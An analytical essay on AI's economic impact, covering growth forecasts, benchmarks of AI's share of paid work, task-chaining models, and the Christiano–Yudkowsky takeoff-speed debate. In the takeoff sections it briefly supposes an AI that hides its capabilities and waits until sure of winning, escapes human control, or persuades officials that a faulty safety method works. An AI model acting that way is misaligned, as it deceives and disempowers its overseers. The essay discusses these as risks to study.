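People may disagree about AI's effect on output because they expect different rates of AI progress or because they expect the economy to respond differently to the same progress. To separate these two causes, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for forecasts of American growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for the probability of each scenario. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title.

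In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can work in any home or factory. Even then, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, compared with 2.5 percent in their overall forecast. AI experts expected 5.3 percent in the rapid scenario. The economists' forecasts imply that American GDP in 2050 would be 25 percent larger in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast.

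If σ is 0.5 and all displaced workers move to the remaining work, AI could raise output by 25 percent by doing 11 percent of the economy's work for free. The economists were considering an AI that could do most of that work. They must therefore expect either that firms will use only a small part of what AI can do, or that using it will raise output far less than the formula implies. Many of them wrote that new technologies take decades to spread, that human labour would remain a bottleneck in some industries, and that power stations and data centres take years to build.

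Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84 percent came from uncertainty within each economist's own forecasts. Another 16.1 percent came from economists expecting different growth in the same AI scenario, and only 0.3 percent came from their different views of how fast AI would progress. They conclude that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded in an earlier analysis that experts disagreed mainly about AI's progress.

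The economists disagreed about AI progress, even though the figure was only 0.3 percent. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. Their disagreement hardly affected the growth forecasts because most of them expected similar growth in every scenario. The median forecast for 2030 was 2.0 percent with slow progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Disagreement about the pace of progress would matter much more among people who expect AI to cause explosive growth.

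Each scenario also combined cognitive work and robotics, so two economists could choose the same one while imagining different kinds of AI. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect on their results. But the respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics may therefore be about how much physical work AI will be able to do.

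## How many kinds of work AI can do now

How much AI can raise output today depends on how much of the economy's work it can already do. The two tests that come closest to measuring this are the Remote Labor Index, which uses complete freelance projects, and OpenAI's GDPval, which uses single tasks from occupations done mainly on computers. AI's scores on both have risen very fast, but nobody can yet turn either score into a share of the world's costs.

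### Complete freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, a website for hiring remote workers. Each comes with a description of the work, the files needed to do it and the freelancer's finished product. The projects include logos, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

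An AI agent (a model that can use software and work through many steps by itself) receives the description and files. Three evaluators then compare its product with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if most evaluators think its product is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5 percent. Many results looked amateurish or were incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, reached 21.3 percent.

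Some of the rise to 15.8 percent came from giving the agents more computing and feedback. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains that the first agents could spend at most $30 on computing for each project. Fable 5 could spend up to $150, and a second agent criticised its drafts until they were good enough or the budget ran out. The latest jump probably came more from the model itself, since Fable 5.1 scored only 17.9 percent in the same comparison as Fable 5.2.

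The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires physical labour, teamwork or conversations with the client, and work that takes a long time to show whether it succeeded. Most of these exclusions probably make AI look more capable than it is across all remote work. But the researchers also left out back-end programming, which AI does well, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web browser.

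### Single professional tasks

OpenAI drew the tasks in GDPval from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Within those sectors, it chose the mainly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The tasks take an experienced professional about seven hours on average, and each ends in a document, spreadsheet, presentation or similar product. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field then compares the AI's product with a professional's without knowing which is which.

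In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional on about 47 percent of GDPval tasks. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3 percent. OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra didn't include a GDPval score, EconoTimes noted in October. Scores are already so high that the test can measure little further progress.

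GDPval covers more of the economy than the Remote Labor Index does, but its tasks come with more of the preparation already done. Somebody has decided what the task is, written detailed instructions and gathered the files, all of which is part of the work in most jobs.

### Why the scores were so far apart

In 2025 AI seemed close to matching professionals on one test, GDPval, and nearly useless on another, the Remote Labor Index. The gap lasted into 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent on GDPval and 6.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index.

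Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter from an organisation that follows the economics of AI, attributes the gap mainly to how well the tests specify the work. GDPval tasks are self-contained and require little knowledge of a particular workplace, whereas the instructions given to a freelancer leave more to work out.

Whole projects are also harder because one bad part can ruin the rest. If a project had five independent tasks and AI had a 47 percent chance of doing each one well, it would complete the whole project 2.3 percent of the time (0.47⁵). That is almost exactly what the best agent managed in 2025. But the same calculation gives 44 percent for GPT-5.5, about seven times its actual score of 6.3 percent. Matching that score would require about 17 tasks per project, even though the projects hadn't changed.

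So the kind of work must matter too. The Remote Labor Index includes many design, animation, architecture and audio projects, while GDPval is mostly documents and spreadsheets. A project's length seems to matter much less. The Center for AI Safety found that AI succeeded about as often on projects that took freelancers a long time as on short ones. AI could finish in minutes some programming that would take a person hours, but it couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

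### Gains in clusters

In 2025, AI's few successes on the Remote Labor Index were mostly in editing audio, making images, writing reports and programming interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often failed at architecture, game development and web development because they couldn't look at their own work, notice what was wrong and fix it.

Nobody has published the newest scores by field, but Anthropic's results on other tests suggest where Fable 5.2 improved most.

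| Kind of work | Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling simulated robots | RoboDojo Sim | 27.6% | 64.9% |
| Reading charts | Chartography | 44.8% | 73.4% |
| Freelance projects | Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% |
| Scientific research | Terminal-Bench-Science | 52.6% | 74.6% |
| Business workflows | AutomationBench | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| Using a computer | OSWorld 2.1 | 83.5% | 89.3% |
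| Office knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 61.5% | 66.1% |

The three largest gains were all in work that depends heavily on vision, which fits the weakness Mazeika and colleagues found a year earlier. Office knowledge work improved much less, though it had plenty of room to improve. I think the most likely explanation is that better vision helped with many kinds of work at once. If so, the range of work AI can do will tend to grow in jumps, as each general weakness disappears, rather than one occupation at a time.

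Scores from different tests can't show which fields AI is best at, because the tasks differ in difficulty. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5 percent on tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take people several hours. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a much harder test covering 11 fields, including finance and law. The best model scored 12 percent overall at the test's launch.

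Different models are also best at different kinds of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering. A company can buy several models and use each for what it does best, so the economy can use AI for somewhat more kinds of work than any one model can do.

### Gaps within a job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how one of its researchers tried to hand over three parts of his job to AI that February. Claude built a working copy of the website for the *GATE* growth model, but many of its numbers were wrong. It also wrote an article, which he would rather have rewritten from scratch. The third task was copying a finished article into the newsletter's publishing software, a tedious job that takes him about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied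 the text but made up the footnotes.

Models have improved a lot since then, but gaps like these affect how much AI saves even on the steps it does well. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, which models a job as a sequence of steps. A person has to check the result when AI does a single step between two human steps, but if AI does several steps in a row (a "chain"), the person checks only the last result. For example, a data scientist might let AI find the data, analyse it and draft the report, then read only the draft.

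A longer chain needs fewer checks but is more likely to contain a mistake. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person 30 minutes, or 300 minutes in total. Checking AI's work takes 10 minutes, whether the check covers one step or ten. If the person finds a mistake, AI redoes everything since the last check and the person checks again. The table shows the average human time the job takes, not counting AI's own time.

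| Chance that AI gets a step right | AI does every other step | AI does five steps in a row | AI does all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 233 minutes | 279 minutes | 1,654 minutes |
| 80% | 213 minutes | 181 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 95% | 203 minutes | 163 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 99% | 201 minutes | 161 minutes | 11 minutes |

AI does half of the steps in each of the first two columns, but it saves more time when those steps are consecutive, provided it is reliable enough. At 60 percent reliability, long chains of steps fail so often that the person should check every step. At 95 percent, making AI more reliable at the same five steps saves only about two more minutes, while letting it do the other five as well saves almost two and a half hours.

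It can make sense to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose AI is 98 percent reliable at nine of the ten steps but only 30 percent reliable at the fifth. If the fifth step were the whole job, the person should do it, because doing it takes 30 minutes and checking AI's attempts would take 33 on average. But in the ten-step job, doing the fifth step by hand splits AI's work into two chains that each need checking, and the person spends 52 minutes in total. If AI does all ten steps, the person spends only 40 minutes, even though many attempts fail.

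These savings depend on the person noticing mistakes. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the actual 3D model it delivered was crude and misshapen. A client would discover this only by opening the model file. Where mistakes are this easy to miss, checks take longer and long chains are riskier.

Demirer and colleagues tested their theory with ratings of which tasks AI could do and data from Anthropic's Economic Index, which records the tasks people use Claude for. The steps people give to AI are consecutive much more often than they would be by chance. AI is also more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it does the neighbouring steps. It does fewer of the steps it could do when those steps are scattered. The researchers relied partly on a language model to order the steps, but they found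 the same pattern in business processes that practitioners had documented.

This is a problem for estimates that multiply the number of exposed tasks by an average saving. Two occupations can have the same share of exposed tasks but gain very different amounts, and a modest improvement in AI can suddenly make a whole chain of tasks worth automating.

### Who uses AI, and for what

The range of work people give AI is another sign of how broad its competence is, because people tend to stop giving it work that it does badly. In the Epoch AI survey of office tasks, workers had handed software design over to AI more often than any other task.

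Long tasks show a similar pattern. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, an OpenAI agent that began as a programming tool. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who weren't software developers. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. At OpenAI, the typical employee in a legal role got 13 times as much text and code from AI in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the typical researcher got more than 50 times as much. So AI use is spreading to other occupations, but technical workers still seem to be increasing their use the most.

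Departments differ much less in how often their users choose the most capable models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) summarises an OpenAI study of companies that pay for ChatGPT. The share of messages sent to these models was 1.18 times as high among users in research departments as for the average business user. Use grew somewhat faster in departments where a new model had improved more on GDPval, with a correlation of 0.34. That would explain only about an eighth of the differences in growth between departments, and with 19 departments the correlation could easily be due to chance.

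A person's job title is also a poor guide to what they use AI for. In an analysis of more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users, OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) reports that 16.8 percent of work messages were about tasks that normally belong to another occupation. Excluding generic work such as writing emails, the share was 43.5 percent. For example, a salesperson might use AI to analyse customer data that would once have gone to an analyst. Counting use by job title would classify this as sales work, although the AI is doing data analysis.

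### Physical work

Both tests leave out physical work, so even perfect scores would tell us nothing about bricklaying or the hands-on part of nursing.

Machines already do a lot of physical work, but mostly in places people have arranged for them. A welding robot repeats the same movements on parts that arrive in the same position, and a dishwasher needs someone to load it. The remaining physical work tends to involve unfamiliar places, irregular objects or other people, as in rewiring an old house. To do this work, AI has to see what is there and decide how to move.

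AI models are quickly getting better at controlling robots in simulation. On RoboDojo Sim, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, compared with 39.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 29.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. This is good evidence that a general model can learn to control robots without a separate AI for each movement. Peter McCluskey's forecast of capable robots by about 2030 depends on general models being able to do this.

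But a real robot can't drop a glass a thousand times without doing any damage, as a simulated one can, and its motors wear out. It also has to be cheap enough to compete with a person's wages and safe enough to work near people, and factories have to build it in large numbers. I therefore think AI can do very little of the remaining physical work today, though the simulation results make me less confident that this will still be true in five years.

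### From test scores to a cost share

Breadth of competence is a share of the economy's costs, but the Remote Labor Index gives a share of projects. Converting a share of projects into a share of costs takes several assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. This table starts from the 46 percent of American wages that go to jobs people can do entirely from home. Each row keeps the assumptions above it and adds one more.

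| Assumption | Share of American wages that AI could earn |
|---|---|
| AI can do 41.3 percent of this work | 19% |
| The work it can do is cheaper than average, as in 2025 | 9% |
| It can do nothing in the Upwork categories that the index leaves out | 3% |

The second row uses the projects' prices. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects in 2025 but would have earned only 1.2 percent of their total value, because it succeeded on the cheaper ones. The ratio between these percentages is based on just six projects, so it may be quite different now. The last row treats Upwork's categories as equally large and is certainly too pessimistic, since AI can do a lot of back-end programming.

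I guess the true figure for the United States is between the first two rows, though the first row isn't a firm upper limit because it leaves out remote tasks within jobs that are partly in person. The share for the world is probably lower, because fewer people in poor countries work at computers. To double world output eventually, AI would have to do 16 to 38 percent of paid work almost for free, and even the 19 percent is near the bottom of that range.

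AI's work on these projects also costs money. Suppose a client tries AI first on a $200 project, the median price, and hires a freelancer if it fails. If AI has a 41.3 percent chance of success, the client saves money on average only if AI's attempt and the checking cost less than $83. Fable 5's spending limit was $150 per project, although the Center for AI Safety set that limit high enough that most attempts would cost less.

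A test of AI's breadth across the whole world economy would have to sample all paid work, in proportion to what people spend on each kind. That would include farming, child care and running a shop, which can't be given to an AI as a folder of files. People would also have to grade most of the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, almost three times the score from human evaluators.

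Some people who build AI tests don't think the tests should cover the whole economy. Kan and colleagues expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models are worth their price, so they deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but such a test can't show how much of the economy's work AI can do.

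OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) has the widest-reaching data so far. It sorts people's use of ChatGPT into 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries. Economists could match these activities to wages and estimate how much of the world's paid work people bring to ChatGPT. They would still need to find out how well ChatGPT does each activity and how much of the work the person does afterwards.

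## Whether output would rise before AI becomes general

AI that could do a fifth of the economy's work might raise world output a lot, but only if firms had time to put it to use. If AI went from a fifth of the work to all of it within a year, most firms would never use the earlier version. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researchers who both expect AI to transform the world, have argued for years about whether such a fast jump is more likely than slower progress.

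### Christiano's four-year test

Christiano (2018) reasons in *Takeoff speeds* that, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, somebody will build very powerful AI before anybody builds incredibly powerful AI. He expects the earlier AI to be worth a great deal already. He imagines AI that raises world growth to about 50 percent a year, followed some years later by AI that raises it to 100 percent or more.

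Under Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. The four years have to end first because any four-year period that included a one-year doubling would pass automatically. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, about six times today's rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring faster world growth than any in modern history.

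AI Impacts checked the same four-to-one ratio against estimates of past output. Before 3000 BC, world output seems to have sometimes doubled in a given number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It doesn't seem to have done so since. That supports Christiano a little, although estimates of Stone Age output are close to guesswork.

Whether output would rise before AI becomes general matters for safety as well as for incomes. If output doubled over four years before that point, governments would see that something extraordinary was happening and could learn from AI systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones.

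### Adding AI's output to people's

Christiano later worked through a simple case in which AI can replace people at anything, so total output is AI's output plus people's. Suppose AI's output triples every year, and treat people's output as fixed at 1. World output first doubles within a year when AI's output grows from 1 to 3, which raises the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI's output was about 0.01, so the total was about 1. Total output therefore almost doubled over those four years, and including ordinary growth in people's output makes it a full doubling.

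AI and people may also produce more together than they would separately. The last column of this table assumes that equal amounts of AI and human work yield four times what either would yield alone, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2. People's own output grows by 3 percent a year. Each figure is the factor by which world output grows in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so anything above 2 passes the test.

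| Yearly growth in AI's output | AI simply adds to people's output | AI and people complement each other |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| 3-fold | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 5-fold | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 12-fold | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Complementarity between AI and people makes takeoff slower because the first small amounts of AI are worth more when AI has plenty of people to work with. One source of complementarity is that AI handles short tasks better than long ones, and Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30 percent chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow. Others expect AI to gain so much from working without people that complementarity would hardly matter.

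Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, AI would fail the test in both columns, but at the company's more recent pace of about 2.4-fold a year, it would pass easily. The result changed within a few months, and revenue is only a rough guide to what AI produces.

When he wrote the essay, Christiano put the chance of failing his own test at about 30 percent. He later raised it to between 40 and 50 percent, mostly for cases near the boundary, and gave less than 10 percent to a jump with almost no economic warning. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that in November 2026 he gave a one-in-three chance that, unless developers slow down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If that happened and output then exploded,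 his 2018 prediction would be wrong, because a four-year doubling could not fit into that year.

### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden change

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay close to its usual trend, growing by perhaps 5 percent a year, until an AI that nobody could control killed everyone.

He thinks the skills that matter may arrive together. Evolution selected our ancestors for things like chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, yet the resulting brains could also build nuclear power stations. Chimpanzees can't build even part of one, because the job needs physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else at once. If a modest change in design gave AI similarly general abilities, a system that can do almost anything could quickly follow one with limited commercial uses.

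A small improvement can also have a large effect if it crosses a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each fission leads on average to 0.999 more, and grows if it leads to 1.001. Yudkowsky expects AI that improves AI, the most extreme form of the research loop, to behave the same way.

Even if useful narrow AI arrives years before general AI, Yudkowsky doubts that it will reach most of the economy in time. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time if testing and approval still took months. Immigration laws would still restrict migration even if translation software were perfect. Allowing more migration and house building could already make the world much richer, but governments mostly refuse. He expects them to be just as slow to let AI build houses. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano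 On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car.

Another reason for a quiet period is that a dangerous AI might hide what it can do. If it could conceal most of its plans but not all of them, it would do best to behave well and wait until it was confident of winning. In the meantime, people would see a useful product and ordinary growth.

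### Chimpanzees, coding assistants and revenue

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select for scientific ability. Chimpanzees gained little from being slightly better at science, so a small change that would have made them much better at it could go unused for a long time. AI companies constantly look for changes that make their products more useful, so they would find most such changes early. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years before remembering to set up a sales department.

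Yudkowsky replies that humans are still proof that some small changes bring very wide competence, and that nothing guarantees companies will find weaker, profitable versions first. Christiano has the stronger argument, because we can learn little from chimpanzees about a technology that thousands of people are paid to make useful. But his argument doesn't rule out large jumps. When Claude's vision improved in 2026, its success rate on complete freelance projects more than doubled between two versions released within months of each other. That jump spanned many kinds of work, though Claude was already earning billions before it.

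They also disagree about how AI research would speed up. Christiano expects AI to make the whole field twice as fast before it makes it a hundred times as fast. The next doubling might then take six months, and the one after that three months. Progress would become explosive but start from a pace people could follow. Yudkowsky asked whether the prediction could ever come true if human journal editors stayed slow. Christiano replied that he meant the speed of the whole system, delays included, and that he would be wrong if that speed never doubled. He also accepted that takeoff would probably be sudden if people refused for years to let AI do AI research and then changed their minds.

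In 2021 Christiano thought that Codex, OpenAI's first well-known programming model, still wasn't useful. He predicted that coding assistants would be poor at first, then slightly better, and would greatly speed up programming well before anything drastic happened. Those predictions have largely held. He also expected spending on AI research, and probably AI revenue, to reach trillions of dollars a year before takeoff. Both are still far below that.

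He later suggested using AI revenue to choose between the two views. Suppose someone who believes in a fast takeoff thinks it will begin when annual AI revenue is between $10 million and $10 trillion, and is equally likely to begin in each of the six tenfold steps in that range. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $131 billion is already past four of the six, so this person would have given only a 31 percent chance that revenue would get so high without a takeoff. A slow takeoff requires revenue to pass this point, so reaching it should roughly triple the odds of a slow takeoff.

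Critics object that believing in a fast takeoff doesn't commit anyone to a forecast of how much revenue earlier AI will earn. This is a good objection because the result depends almost entirely on the assumed revenue range. If the range began at $100 billion, we would learn almost nothing from today's revenue.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Tom Davidson, who later worked on the network model of research fields, distinguished capability takeoff, which is how quickly AI becomes able to do more, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly it changes the world. The debate often confused the two. Yudkowsky's points about regulation concern impact, and his point about chimpanzees concerns capability.

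In a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson measures capability takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could readily do all of them. It doesn't matter for this measure whether firms actually use the AI. He gave these odds, which he said were still changing a lot:

| Time from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks | Probability |
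|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 10% |
| Less than 1 year | 25% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% |
| Less than 10 years | 80% |

His best guess was that going from 20 to 100 percent would take 10,000 times as much effective (software-adjusted) compute. He thought effective compute in the largest training runs would probably be growing at least fivefold a year by then, and possibly a hundredfold. Growth of 10,000 times would take a little under six years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one. So takeoff could be fast without any sudden discovery, because AI was improving steeply.

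Davidson expected AI's impact to lag behind its abilities. He guessed that if AI did what people wanted, the economy would take about ten years to go from using it for 20 percent of tasks to using it for more than 95 percent, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers resist when their jobs are threatened, and people hesitate to hand over important decisions. If AI escaped human control, its impact could come all at once, because its use would no longer depend on human permission.

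A short capability takeoff also makes the lag worse. Handing a fifth of a job to AI usually means reorganising the rest, and a firm won't spend three years on this if AI may be able to do the whole job by the end.

AI may already be near Davidson's starting point of 20 percent of cognitive work. Judging by the freelance tests, AI could earn 9 to 19 percent of American wages. If half of wages pay for cognitive work, as Jones and Tonetti suppose, that is 18 to 38 percent of cognitive work. Davidson thought AI at 20 percent could readily add about $10 trillion a year to world output. The two largest sellers of AI have sales of around a hundredth of that, so either the tests overstate AI's abilities or its economic impact is already far behind them.

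He put only a 15 percent chance on AI becoming able to disempower humanity while its economic impact was still below $3 trillion a year. That much impact would require AI to do only about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, and he expected an AI that dangerous to be able to do more than 60 percent. But AI could become that dangerous before its impact reached $3 trillion if it improved quickly, firms adopted it slowly and AI companies kept using their best systems for research.

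Cotra (2026, *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*) thinks the distinction between AI becoming general and AI transforming the physical world now explains much of the disagreement about AI's risks. Many people who aren't worried expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly all cognitive work, within a few years, but think it will change the physical world slowly. She suggests watching technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace they would make in each calendar year if AI took over all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028. The answer would show how much physical experiments hold AI back, probably before world output did.

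### How weak links hide the approach

Output may also rise little while AI spreads, even if firms adopt it immediately. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of the economy's tasks every year for ten years and does them 100 times as productively as people did. Suppose also that the workers it frees move to the remaining tasks at once. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

| Tasks automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
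|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 90% | 17 | 28 | 63 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At σ = 1, each tenth of the tasks multiplies output by 1.6. At σ = 0.3, the first tenth raises output by about 16 percent and the last tenth raises it almost sixfold, because the last tasks were limiting output from everything else. If workers couldn't change jobs, even more of the gain would come from the last tasks. With σ = 0.5 and no job changes, the first half of the tasks would only double output, and the last tenth would multiply it by 11.

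This is consistent with Christiano's point that complementarity makes takeoff slower, because complementarity raises the value of whatever is scarce. While AI is scarce, a little of it adds a lot to output. Once AI is abundant at the tasks it can do, human work on the other tasks becomes the scarce input.

The economy in the table passes Christiano's test at every σ if AI takes over all the tasks in ten years, but fails at every σ if AI does so in three. Weak links therefore make the early years look less impressive than AI's abilities would suggest, but whether those years include a four-year doubling depends on how fast AI takes over more tasks.

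### Losing control before growth accelerates

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo thinks GDP is the wrong measure for this debate. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks of AI. He argues that this could easily come years before output accelerates, though he doesn't claim that it must.

Raising world output means automating many jobs, so AI has to be cheaper than the people who do them. It also means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Gaining political power, by contrast, might take only one AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. That AI might only have to persuade officials that a faulty safety method worked and that the people warning about it were paranoid, and some respected experts would probably be saying the same anyway.

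Some of his other scenarios don't involve an AI with plans of its own. Rival governments might keep their best AI secret, so it never reached the market. AI that is good at persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on what to do.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't speed up much until around 1850. For people in the conquered countries, the point of no return came long before growth sped up. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison. One obvious weakness is that the ships and guns that won those wars weren't the machines that later raised output, whereas the same AI systems might do both.

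He would rather judge takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people are, how many developers are close to the lead, and how strange the world has become. These conditions could be favourable even if output didn't grow, or unfavourable even if it took four years to double. For example, an AI that cost $10,000 per hour of thinking might outmanoeuvre its opponents while being far too expensive to replace office workers.

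Christiano chose output because he thought it would be a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantages. It is also practical, because it covers everything people buy and sell, nobody can pass the test with an impressive demonstration, and statisticians around the world measure it for other reasons, whereas two people could disagree about whether the same year was strange. Kokotajlo's argument is a strong reason not to treat normal growth as a sign of safety. It is a much weaker reason to ignore growth if it accelerates, since an economy growing by 19 percent a year would be hard to explain without very capable AI.

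### Nordhaus's tests and the Stanford tracker

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate, looked for early signs of what he called an economic singularity, in which improvements in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly. He proposed six:

- capital can easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above one)
- productivity growth is rising
- capital's share of income is rising
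- capital is growing faster than output
- computers and software are a rising share of capital
- productivity gains that official statistics miss are rising

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity wasn't near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows three of his signs of a singularity, on productivity, capital's share and information capital, and adds others such as interest rates and energy use. It drops two because they are hard to measure, and the ratio of capital to output because that could rise or fall, since each machine might produce far more in an automated economy.

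These were the readings for the United States on July 1, 2026:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; electricity generation; information equipment as a share of equipment; software compared with research |
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share of costs along the supply chain, both for electronics and for the industry where it is highest |
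| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab judges that, overall, there is no decisive evidence of transformation. The direct measures of growth all look ordinary. In another version of the tracker, the lab rated interest rates neutral and gave the other 11 indicators the same ratings.

To rate an indicator, the lab estimates how much it normally varied before 2020 and simulates what it might have done since if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A reading in the top 5 percent of these simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild. Six of the 12 indicators reached one of these levels, compared with the two or so, perhaps three, that we would expect by chance if nothing had changed since 2010.

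However, the lab deliberately counts a long trend as evidence if it continues. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets were both rising well before ChatGPT, so both strong readings could come from decades of ordinary computerisation. Several indicators also measure nearly the same thing, which makes six high readings less surprising than if all 12 were independent.

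The tracker would be good at detecting the scenario Christiano describes, in which firms invest heavily and output then speeds up over several years. It could completely miss the scenario Yudkowsky describes, because he expects every growth indicator to stay neutral until the end.

### Famous proofs and ordinary growth

In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days of the proof, AI had also helped to separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty and to settle a series of smaller conjectures.

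*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who called the proof the warning sign that people had most often named in advance. He expects the methods to work for anything with a definite test, which includes much of AI research. AI's abilities jumped far ahead of forecasts that month while output stayed on trend, which fits his view well. The preceding years fit it less well, because AI became broader through a long series of products that millions of people paid for, and regulation did little to keep it out of programming.

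Christiano's view fits those years better. It is also consistent with ordinary growth today, because by his arithmetic, four years before the explosion, AI that triples its output every year still produces only 1 percent as much as people do. But he expected AI to be worth trillions before it became dangerous, and he now thinks it could be dangerous within a year.

Economists who stress weak links can easily reconcile their view with AI's mathematical proofs, because the world spends so little on pure mathematics. Davies (2026), in *mathematics and compounding*, adds that a single success doesn't produce lasting growth. If AI replaced every lawyer by 2030, it couldn't replace them again in 2031, so rapid growth would require AI to keep taking over new kinds of work.

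Moll and Imas think double-digit growth needs several things to happen together: automation has to spread quickly across the whole economy, people have to keep spending on what machines make, firms have to find buyers and invest, AI-driven cyberattacks mustn't destroy much, and AI has to automate research. They have bet that American output per person won't grow by 15 percent or more in any year through 2033. If they are right, output per person can't double in any four-year period through 2033. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth in the final year is 15.4 percent, which is too slow to double output in four years.

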